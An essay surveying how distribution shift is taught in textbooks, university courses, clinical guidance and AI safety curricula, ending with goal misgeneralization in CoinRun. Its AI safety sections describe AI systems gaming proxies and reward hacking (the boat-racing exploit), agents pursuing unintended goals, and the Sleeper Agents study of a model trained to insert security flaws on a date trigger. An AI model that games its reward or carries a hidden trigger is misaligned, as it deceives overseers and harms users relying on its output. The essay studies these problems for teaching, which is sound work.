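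Hardt and Recht also describe the origins of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which many students train their first network. The original training digits came from about 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau, and the test digits came from 500 high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting them into new training and test sets. This made the dataset a fairer test of learning methods, but it also removed a natural shift that beginners could have studied.

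Newer introductions can be even briefer. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) gives shift one of its 30 short chapters and describes the harm as a drop in performance.

### What the courses assign

University courses on the subject mostly teach from papers. The table compares the Technion seminar with five American courses: Hashimoto's at Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), Columbia's *Topics in Trustworthy AI*, Gokhale's at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and Zrnic's at Stanford (2026), on making AI systems reliable and scientifically sound. The dates for Hashimoto's course and the Columbia course are inferred from the calendar.

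| Course | Time on shift | Main readings on shift | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS329D (about 2023) | Most of the term | Shimodaira on weighting, the 2010 adaptation bound, IRM | None |
| Pennsylvania CIS 5270 (2026) | 2 of 20 lectures | Label-shift correction, domain-adversarial training, ImageNet-C | 3 lectures |
| Columbia B9145 (about 2025) | 3 of 11 sessions | The 2010 adaptation bound, DomainBed, a method for dividing up a loss | Parts of several sessions |
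| UMBC CMSC 491/691 (2024) | 4 of 12 topics | Domain-adversarial training, DomainBed, OpenOOD | None |
| Stanford STATS 357 (2026) | 2 of 18 lectures | To be decided | None |
| Technion seminar (2025) | Most topics | Papers, to be announced | None |

None of the six courses lists a required book. Gokhale recommends three general references in the UMBC syllabus, including *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, but doesn't expect students to buy a book. Gokhale is also writing a book on robust learning for computer vision. In *Reliable Statistical Learning*, an earlier syllabus for the Columbia course, Namkoong writes that there is no textbook and lists ten references on subjects such as statistics, optimisation and fairness. Namkoong is especially concerned that models fail on minority groups and unusual inputs when the data shift.

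The 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues isn't on any of these lists, but a 2019 seminar at Pennsylvania kept a copy among its papers, so some students have had access to it. At the same university, Wong (2022) taught the types of shift from lecture notes, *Distribution shift*, as one of the ways a machine-learning project can go wrong. The engineering courses are an exception to the rule about books. Huyen's lecture notes for another Stanford course refer students to *Designing Machine Learning Systems* for the full text.

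Four of the six courses have published their readings, and no paper on shift appears in all four. The paper on domain-adversarial training appears in three, the most of any. The 2010 bound, DomainBed, *Test-Time Training* (on updating a model with each new input) and the paper that recommended temperature scaling each appear in two. None of the four courses assigns the paper by Zhao and colleagues, which shows that matching two domains' features can turn a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong. Lecturers may explain this in class, but a student who only did the reading would learn the method and not its best-known failure.

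The courses cover OOD detection even less. Only Gokhale's gives it a separate topic, with papers on softmax confidence, a gradient-based detector and OpenOOD. In the other schedules, the closest material is in the sessions on uncertainty.

The University of Pennsylvania course has the most sensible sequence for uncertainty. It covers covariate and label shift in the fifth week, calibration and conformal prediction in the sixth, and uncertainty in language models in the seventh. Its reading list connects shift to conformal prediction with one paper on prediction sets under covariate shift and another on prediction sets under label shift. A student who learned conformal prediction alone might assume that its guarantee holds under any change of population. Zrnic similarly follows a lecture on conformal prediction with one on prediction under shift.

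These syllabuses are a small and biased sample. They are public, nearly all American and mostly for graduate students, and the courses are mainly about reliability, so they probably cover shift much more than an ordinary machine-learning course does. The courses aren't fully independent, since the Columbia course uses Hashimoto's slides. Several schedules are tentative, and it's hard to tell from a lecture's title what the teacher covered.

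### Do goals come up?

Many of the textbooks cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, but usually far from the material on shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* is unusual in covering both in one section. Its paragraph on reinforcement learning describes environments that cooperate or compete with a program, such as other drivers who react to a self-driving car. It doesn't discuss whether the program has learned the intended goal.

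Murphy's chapter on reinforcement learning, about 400 pages after the one on shift, includes a closely related problem. In off-policy learning, a developer uses records of one policy, or way of acting, to train or judge another. Importance weights can correct for the difference, but the weight for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the weights for each step. If each step independently kept 90% of the effective sample size, 50 steps would keep only about 0.5%. Murphy lists this problem as "the curse of horizon". The weights correct an estimate of the new policy's reward, but they can't be used to predict what the policy would pursue in situations missing from the records.

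The Pennsylvania and Columbia courses also cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves both subjects. People compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, and these can become very different from the ones people compared. The second model may therefore be least reliable on the answers that training favours. The Pennsylvania schedule puts covariate shift in week 5 and RLHF in week 12, and none of the 43 papers on its list is about RLHF, so the lecturer has to connect the two topics.

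None of the published lists includes the papers that introduced goal misgeneralization. The closest reading, assigned in the first week of Hashimoto's course, is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which covers networks that rely on cues that work on the usual tests but fail elsewhere. The roadside detector relied on such a cue, but it had no goal to pursue, so when the cue failed it just made mistakes. To see how a learned cue could become a goal that a system competently pursues, a student would also need an example of a system that acts over many steps.

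## What are clinicians taught about dataset shift?

Most clinicians never take a machine-learning course, but many have to respond to a model's alerts. The best-known text for them is a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with a model that the University of Michigan Hospital used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, the model, made by the medical-records software company Epic Systems, raised so many spurious alerts that the hospital's clinical AI committee switched it off.

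Finlayson and colleagues blame changes in patients' demographics during the pandemic, and add that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, which is a different kind of shift. Suppose 20 of every 100 feverish patients had bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, and Covid then brought in another 100 feverish patients, only 2 of whom had it. The risk for a feverish patient falls from 20% to 11%, so p(y|x) has changed. A model that relies on fever now raises twice as many alerts but finds only two more cases.

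The letter also defines dataset shift more narrowly than technical texts do, as a mismatch in the data that makes a system underperform. The vaccinated town from the earlier patient example might not count under that definition, because the model's accuracy rises there. Yet the letter includes a very similar example, in which statins changed people's risk of heart disease and older models' risk estimates became wrong.

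### Fourteen questions for a hospital

Most of the letter is a checklist of 14 questions, of which three are about technology, six about population and setting, and five about behaviour. For each one, Finlayson and colleagues separate what frontline clinicians should report from what the committee should check. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives the evidence. These are five of the cases:

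| Cause | What changed | Effect | Clinicians should report | The committee should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New records software in intensive care | A model that predicted deaths suddenly got worse | Models that behave differently after an update | Check that each input still means the same thing |
| Setting | An arthritis model moved from a university hospital to a public one | AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 | Outputs that seem less sensible in the new setting | First run the model without showing anyone its output |
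| Population | Doctors began prescribing statins | Estimates of heart risk became wrong | Risks that are consistently too high or too low | Monitor accuracy and calibration |
| Behaviour | New billing codes for sepsis | Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, almost overnight | Models that depend on diagnostic codes | Ask about planned changes to coding |
| Behaviour | Doctors marked moles with a skin marker | A melanoma detector's specificity varied by up to 40% | Subtle changes in practice | Coordinate with clinical departments |

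(Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a detector correctly clears.)

The behavioural cases are the most useful addition to the technical literature. Medical records describe what staff do as well as patients' health. One study in the supplement found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more informative than the result. If a hospital makes such a test routine, a model may raise its risk estimates for patients who are no sicker than before.

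Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to notice when a model's predictions differ from their judgement, and to consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. One clinician's experience is weak evidence. In the vaccinated town, a doctor who sees 20 old patients will find about 4 ill, while the model's estimates imply 8. Even if the model were right, the doctor would see 4 or fewer by chance about 5% of the time. A committee that pools reports from ten doctors can be much more confident. Clinicians can also come to rely on a model too heavily to judge it independently. The supplement cites evidence that radiologists became worse at finding breast cancer when they used computer-aided detection.

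The checklist's advice on repairs is less detailed. It includes retraining among the remedies for all 14 questions, but doesn't explain how many new cases retraining takes or where the labels come from. Early in a pandemic, a hospital has few new cases and few labels.

### Detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a model can learn about a hospital instead of a disease. They worried that doctors would overestimate such a model's accuracy and harm patients. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept Indiana purely for testing. These are the AUROC results:

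| Training data | New images from the training source | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH did excellently on the combined test but worse on each hospital separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's, so an image's source was very useful for predicting pneumonia. In the combined test, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861.

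A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on images from the same sources but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

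The natural experiment is less clear than this artificial one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are imprecise, and the sources labelled pneumonia differently. The network trained on both sources also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling data may have helped, but it would have been a mistake to trust the score of 0.931. A hospital considering a model should therefore ask for separate results from each site.

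These networks are old, but the problem is common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 86 radiology algorithms. On outside data, 81% of them were less accurate, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) found that the usual tests overestimated accuracy by 20% on average across 13 clinical datasets.

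### The sepsis model before and after the pandemic

Epic's sepsis model was already weak before Covid. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The researchers were concerned about sepsis care nationally because hundreds of hospitals used the model. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

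HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that all of those stays fell between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens*, a plain-language account for health professionals, is therefore misleading when it says the pandemic made the model ineffective.

Dataset shift may explain part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Epic built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic and Michigan also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute,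 one of those researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. A change in the definition of sepsis can lower a model's score even on the same patients.

The same institute's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They were concerned about missed or delayed treatment and the burden of false alerts.

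| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original everywhere, but a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

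The results also depend on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) worry that common methods overstate performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports their AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began. When they counted every prediction, the AUROC was 0.62, and only 4% of positive predictions were right. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. So many false alerts make shift harder to notice, because a nurse who already gets 25 alerts for every real case may not realise when the number rises to 35.

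Staff can also change the labels by responding to alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis used by Wong, Currey and colleagues depends partly on those orders. A false alarm could therefore contribute to a sepsis label that makes the alarm look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, which could already have affected the labels in the same way.

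### Preparing for named shifts

Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria, two of the letter's authors, had argued for more prevention in *From development to deployment*, a 2020 article in the journal *Biostatistics*. They worry that small departures from training conditions can make a medical model unreliable. Their approach has three steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of how the data arise.
2. Mark the relationships that could differ between hospitals or change over time.
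3. Build a model whose predictions don't depend on the marked relationships.

For example, if doctors' habits determine when they order a test, the developer might use the test result but not the time of the order. This approach resembles invariant risk minimization, except that people name the possible changes instead of relying on an algorithm to find them in the data.

A model built this way gives up information that may be useful at the original hospital. The approach is also harder to apply to images. Cropping out the metal tokens wouldn't have solved the problem in the pneumonia study, because the rest of the image also identified the hospital. The model can be stable only to shifts that someone anticipated. A developer working with data from 2013 to 2015 was unlikely to put Covid on the diagram, so hospitals also need the letter's checklist.

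Guides for individual specialties mostly teach the reactive approach. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) warns surgeons that a model's performance can deteriorate, and recommends monitoring it and having a way to suspend it if it fails. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) comes closer to OOD detection, warning dermatologists that a system may give a confident answer about an unfamiliar image when it would be safer to defer. In its main example, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more realistic images, and diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult.

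### Drift as a question of risk

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It lists danger to patients, unfair treatment and breaches of the law among the harms of drift.

Their review is better on consequences than on definitions. They define covariate, target and concept drift as changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), without requiring anything else to stay fixed. By these definitions, the research hospital in the patient example has all three. They also count a manufacturer's new decision threshold as concept drift, although it doesn't change the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

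Accuracy scores don't show how many patients need treatment. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 0.30. In the retirement town, the model's estimates are still correct, but the share of patients who need treatment rises from 50% to 80%. The clinic may therefore need more staff, even though the model doesn't need to be fixed.

Rotalinti and colleagues judge drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden, large drift in a system that decides who gets urgent care may justify suspending it. For a slow, small drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. In one of their examples, a software update to mammography machines tripled the number of women recalled for more tests, even though the AI model hadn't changed.

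To diagnose drift, they suggest first asking whether performance has deteriorated, then checking the population and measurements, and finally the labels. Accuracy rises in the vaccinated town, so a hospital there could stop at the first question. Elsewhere, however, they add that an unexpected improvement also needs investigation.

### Which updates need permission?

Retraining a medical device can create a legal problem, because a significant change normally requires a new submission to the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews along with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their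 likely impact.

A plan for the patient model might allow yearly recalibration, as long as predicted and actual risks agree within each age group. The manufacturer could then correct the estimates in the vaccinated town without a new submission. Adding vaccination status as an input would probably require a new submission, unless the plan also covered new inputs.

The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is from August 2025. It also covers labelling and quality controls (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance doesn't create legally enforceable responsibilities. Manufacturers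 don't need to have a plan, but those that want to update a device this way must follow the plan the FDA authorised.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their devices after release, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) points out. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which are likely to include medical AI. Rotalinti and colleagues expected these duties to phase in by August 2027, but an amendment has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026).

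A change control plan is of little use if nobody notices that a change is needed. Rotalinti and colleagues place the main responsibility for monitoring on manufacturers, and note that regulators don't usually monitor devices continuously. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. For most tools without such a plan, a hospital would be unwise to assume that the manufacturer will notice a problem before the hospital's own staff do.

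## Do AI safety courses teach shift as a safety problem?

Most AI safety courses treat shift as a danger. They are more concerned with systems that act on their own than with systems like clinical models, whose advice doctors can ignore. But the texts with the most technical detail on shift are mainly about confident mistakes, while those about systems with the wrong goals rarely define shift carefully or have students measure it.

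### The papers on the reading lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "robustness to distributional change" as one of five research problems about accidents. Its running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that has learned that harsh products work well on factory floors could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap.

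They assume that developers have few or no labels from the new distribution. The model should still often perform well on the new data, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable and worry that a system relying on it could fail silently. They consider assumptions such as label shift easier to test. In the patient example, old people make up 80% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, so under label shift they must make up between 40% and 80% of all patients. A clinic where 90% of new patients are old can therefore rule out label shift without diagnosing anyone, whereas no mix of ages could rule out covariate shift.

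They also discuss estimating a model's error rate on new data without labels, usually by assuming that certain errors are independent. For example, suppose several models for a two-class problem have the same error rate e, below 50%, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

If the models agree on 82% of inputs, e is 10%. If agreement falls to 58% after a shift, e has risen to 30%. As with agreement-on-the-line, the estimate would be too optimistic if the models relied on the same misleading cue.

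In the paper's most serious example, an autonomous agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power. This agent has a reasonable goal but a false belief. Amodei and colleagues cover faulty objectives separately, under problems such as reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says more than many technical texts about what a system should do once it detects a shift. Asking a person may take too long, or it may be unclear what to ask. A robot that can't hear someone could move closer, and one that can't reliably predict a chemical reaction could try it first in a controlled setting. The paper also suggests an experiment in which a speech recogniser is trained on standard recordings so that its confidence is accurate on noisy or accented speech too. The speech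 systems of 2016 are obsolete, but this would still be a good student project.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put more emphasis on "black swans", extreme events outside anyone's previous experience. They worry about needless deaths and, with more powerful systems, catastrophes. Their main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. A self-driving car can also encounter unusual stop signs that it should ignore, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

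Hendrycks and colleagues also want robustness research to cover "competent errors", citing an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. They give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. In their conclusion, they warn that even if a system has the right objective, a black swan could make it misgeneralize and pursue the wrong goal. This is an early, clear statement of the link between shift and goals, but they spend only a few lines on it and don't propose a way to measure competent errors separately from ordinary ones.

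Courses have used similar categories. A 2023 safety lecture at the University of Illinois listed domain shift under generalization, black swans under robustness, and alignment under its own heading. It also included a warning that neural networks are overconfident.

### A course with a coding assignment

Dan Hendrycks also designed and taught Introduction to ML Safety, a course run by the Center for AI Safety. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an advertisement for the course, describes an eight-week programme for people who already know deep learning, with about five hours a week of readings, videos, homework and coding. The course also covers the risk that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

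The lecture on black swan robustness covers stress tests, mismatches between training and test data, and simulated emergencies. According to *Summary of ML Safety Course*, students learn about ImageNet-C, three other collections of difficult images, and several ways of varying training images. One of these, Mixup, blends two examples and their labels:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂
y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, a picture might be 70% cat and 30% dog, and the network should learn to output those proportions. PixMix, a 2021 method that mixes photographs with patterns such as fractals, improved calibration, anomaly detection and accuracy on damaged images.

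The summary also describes the four image collections as material for adversarial training. A student who trained a model on them could no longer use them to test that model fairly.

The course gives two main reasons for studying anomaly detection. A detector can give an organisation earlier warning of a hazard, and it might identify situations where an AI system would behave maliciously or in unforeseen ways. Students program an anomaly detector, but the robustness assignment is about adversarial examples, so the lecture on black swans has only written questions.

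The course covers goals mostly in a later part on alignment, which includes lectures on honesty and machine ethics. The outline has no lecture on goal misgeneralization. The closest connection is a lecture that uses ideas from anomaly detection to look for proxy gaming, where a system scores well on an imperfect measure of what its designers want.

### A textbook built around proxies

The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) lists no section on distribution shift in its online table of contents, although it lists one on black swans. Its robustness section focuses on proxy gaming and also covers adversarial examples, trojans (hidden functions that an attacker inserts) and AI systems that exploit weaknesses in the systems evaluating them. Hendrycks writes for readers without a technical background and concentrates on catastrophic risks.

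Hendrycks explains that a proxy can become less closely related to the real goal as a system tries harder to maximise the proxy. In one of his examples, officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid a bounty for rat tails, so people bred rats. In another, an AI system playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by hitting the same three targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

This effect is also a form of selection bias, which Storkey included among his types of dataset shift. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution. Over all plans, the average error is zero. But if a system picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, that plan's score will average about 2.2, and half of that will be error. With 1,000 plans, the average rises to about 4.6, and half is still error. The system's own search has selected plans for which the proxy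 is much less accurate than it is for plans in general.

Hendrycks discusses learned goals a few pages earlier, under monitoring. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. He points out that its goal must lead to good performance in training, but many different goals might do so in a particular environment. If every training maze has a green exit in the top right corner, for instance, an agent might learn to look for exits, green things or top right corners, and tests on more mazes of the same kind couldn't reveal which. Corfield raised the same problem in the 2009 book with emeralds that might be green or "grue". A lecturer could use the two passages to show that a learned goal may become visible only after a shift.

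Anomaly detection gets a single paragraph. Hendrycks hopes researchers could extend it to identify "Trojaned, rogue, or scheming AI systems", but he doesn't explain how. The extension would be difficult because detecting an unusual input is different from detecting an unusual aim. If a system had pursued the wrong goal since training, the detector would also have learned to treat some of that system's behaviour as normal.

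### Separating goals from capabilities

Of the textbooks, the *AI Safety Atlas* by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), connects shift to goals most directly. Grey's chapter on this, *Generalization*, takes about 35 minutes to read, and its first section begins with distributions.

Grey defines distributional shift as "a change in the data distribution over time". This is narrower than the standard definition, because it seems to exclude a model that moves from one hospital to another on the same day. Grey's definition also doesn't distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, so a student who read only this chapter wouldn't know when importance weights can help. Grey defines generalization as doing well on data from a different distribution, whereas machine-learning textbooks usually mean doing well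 on new data from the same one.

The chapter is much better on what can go wrong. Grey separates capability robustness, which means staying competent in new conditions, from goal robustness. The example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent could behave in four ways if the coin were somewhere else:

| | Tries to get the coin | Does not try to get the coin |
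|---|---|---|
| Can avoid obstacles | Gets the coin | Runs skilfully past the coin |
| Cannot avoid obstacles | Dies on the way to the coin | Dies on the way to somewhere else |

The top right cell is goal misgeneralization. Like Langosco and colleagues, Grey considers it the dangerous case. That is a good reason to separate the two kinds of robustness, but Grey goes too far in suggesting that an incompetent agent can't do much damage. The agent that overloads the power grid is incompetent in this sense, and a blackout could kill people.

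The definition of goal robustness also needs correcting. Grey calls a system goal robust if the goal it is trying to pursue "remains the same across different distributions". But an agent that has learned to run to the right keeps that goal wherever the coin is, so its goal is robust by this definition. The definition should require the agent to keep pursuing the *intended* goal.

One of Grey's illustrations has a similar problem. A dog learns to sit when it sees its owner's lips move, so it doesn't respond when the owner faces away. The dog relies on an unreliable cue, but nothing in the story shows it skilfully pursuing another goal. The example is more like the roadside detector that recognised the texture of a video game.

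An example about trees works better because it shows students that the problem doesn't require separate periods of training and use. An agent earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent is slow, so trees are plentiful and chopping faster always earns more reward. It learns to chop as fast as possible, becomes good at it, and destroys the forest. The agent causes the shift by improving, and it never stops learning.

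Grey's remedy for CoinRun is to widen the training distribution by putting the coin in different places, so that running right doesn't always lead to it. This works because somebody noticed the coincidence, but a developer would have to notice every other such coincidence to fix it the same way.

The chapter was last updated in December 2023, according to its front page. The overview by Grey and colleagues describes broader contents, including how different training runs can produce different learned algorithms. Other parts of the book have also appeared separately, such as the literature review *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), on evaluations. Lecturers should therefore check for a newer version before assigning the chapter on generalization.

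MIT's *Week 3*, part of a fellowship syllabus online in May 2026, makes goal misgeneralization a learning objective. It describes the concern as models relying on cues that match the reward in training but "diverge in deployment", which describes shift without using the term. The papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues are in the third tier of readings, after the core and recommended tiers. The core readings are mostly about deceptive models, and the harm they describe is misbehaviour that survives safety training.

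One core reading, *Sleeper Agents*, would fit well into a lesson on shift. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Tests using only prompts dated 2023 would not have revealed this deliberately trained "grue" rule.

### Texts with more to calculate

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, takes a more mathematical approach. The harm it addresses is the failure of autonomous systems. It covers how to search for failures, estimate their probability, calculate which states a system can reach, and monitor the system while it runs. The book comes with implementations of the algorithms.

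Estimating a rare failure uses the same weights as correcting covariate shift. Suppose a drone crashes if a gust is more than 4 standard deviations above average, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The probability is about 0.00003 per gust, so an engineer would need about 3.2 million random simulations to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. The engineer can instead simulate much stronger gusts, centred on the crash threshold, and give each one the weight

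w(gust) = normal density / density used in the simulation

About 450 simulations are then enough for the same precision. Weighting works well here because the engineer chooses the simulated distribution and knows both densities exactly.

The answer still depends on the assumed weather. If the drone moves to a place where the standard deviation of gusts is 20% larger, the crash probability is about 14 times as high.

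Guarantees about reachable states depend on similar assumptions. Suppose a drone starts on course, corrects half of its position error every second, and the wind then adds at most 1 metre. The error never exceeds 2 metres, but if the wind can add 2 metres each second, the limit becomes 4. An engineer therefore needs to monitor the wind as well as the drone, because the proof applies only while the wind stays within the assumed range.

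These methods don't require anyone to know what goal a system has learned. The engineer states what the system must do, such as collecting the coin, and searches for situations where it fails. In CoinRun, this would reveal the wrong goal if the simulator could move the coin. If the simulator always put the coin on the right, running more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem.

Beginners can practise OOD detection in a Carpentries Incubator workshop. The workshop's *Overview* puts OOD detection under "safety and uncertainty awareness". The workshop describes the harm as a confident wrong prediction in health care or an autonomous system, and it compares softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores.

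In a coding lesson on softmax scores, students start with logistic regression, a good choice because this linear classifier makes the score's weakness easy to see. If an input's features give a logit of 2, the model is 88% confident. If the model has no constant term, doubling every feature doubles the logit and raises the confidence to 98%. The model can therefore become more confident as an input gets further from its training data.

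### What the courses ask of students

| Text or course | What students calculate or program | How it connects shift to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to ML Safety | An anomaly detector, attacks and defences | In separate lectures |
| Hendrycks | Nothing for the robustness section, which has written review questions | Many goals can fit one training environment |
| Grey | Nothing in the section on goal misgeneralization | Capabilities can survive a shift when the intended goal does not |
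| MIT | Nothing in the week on goals | Cues can match the reward only in training |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Failure probabilities, reachable states | Only through the engineer's statement of what the system must do |
| Carpentries Incubator | Scores for unfamiliar inputs | Not covered |

A book for the general public can reasonably omit calculations, but the omission is a bigger weakness in a course for future researchers. A student can repeat that capabilities and goals generalize separately without knowing how to tell which of them failed. The technical courses teach the calculations, but a student who has programmed four OOD scores may never have asked what a system will do with an input that the detector accepts.

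The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) could help a lecturer teach the two subjects together. It matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and identifies where methods from one field could be useful in the other. The one-to-one matches are a simplification, though, because a single change, such as moving a robot from a factory to an office, can cause ordinary errors, misplaced confidence and the pursuit of a wrong goal.

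CoinRun would also make a good assignment if students recorded how each attempt ended as well as whether the agent got the coin. Suppose two agents each get the coin in 10 of 100 new levels. In the other 90, the first agent dies 85 times and reaches the right-hand end without the coin 5 times, and for the second agent those numbers are reversed. A benchmark that counted only coins would score both agents at 10%. More practice at avoiding obstacles might help the first agent get more coins, but it would only make the second better at reaching the right-hand end.

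## Is goal misgeneralization a kind of dataset shift, and can the standard tools catch it?

Goal misgeneralization is formally a kind of dataset shift. In the best-known example, only the mix of inputs changes, which makes it covariate shift. But reweighting can't correct it when the training data lack the right examples, and most of the detectors researchers have tried on it do no better than chance.

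### What happened in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to play CoinRun, the game in Grey's example. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

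They then trained more agents with the coin moved in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further.

To find out what the original agent had learned, the researchers examined its actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so in all 114 attempts and kept going, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin.

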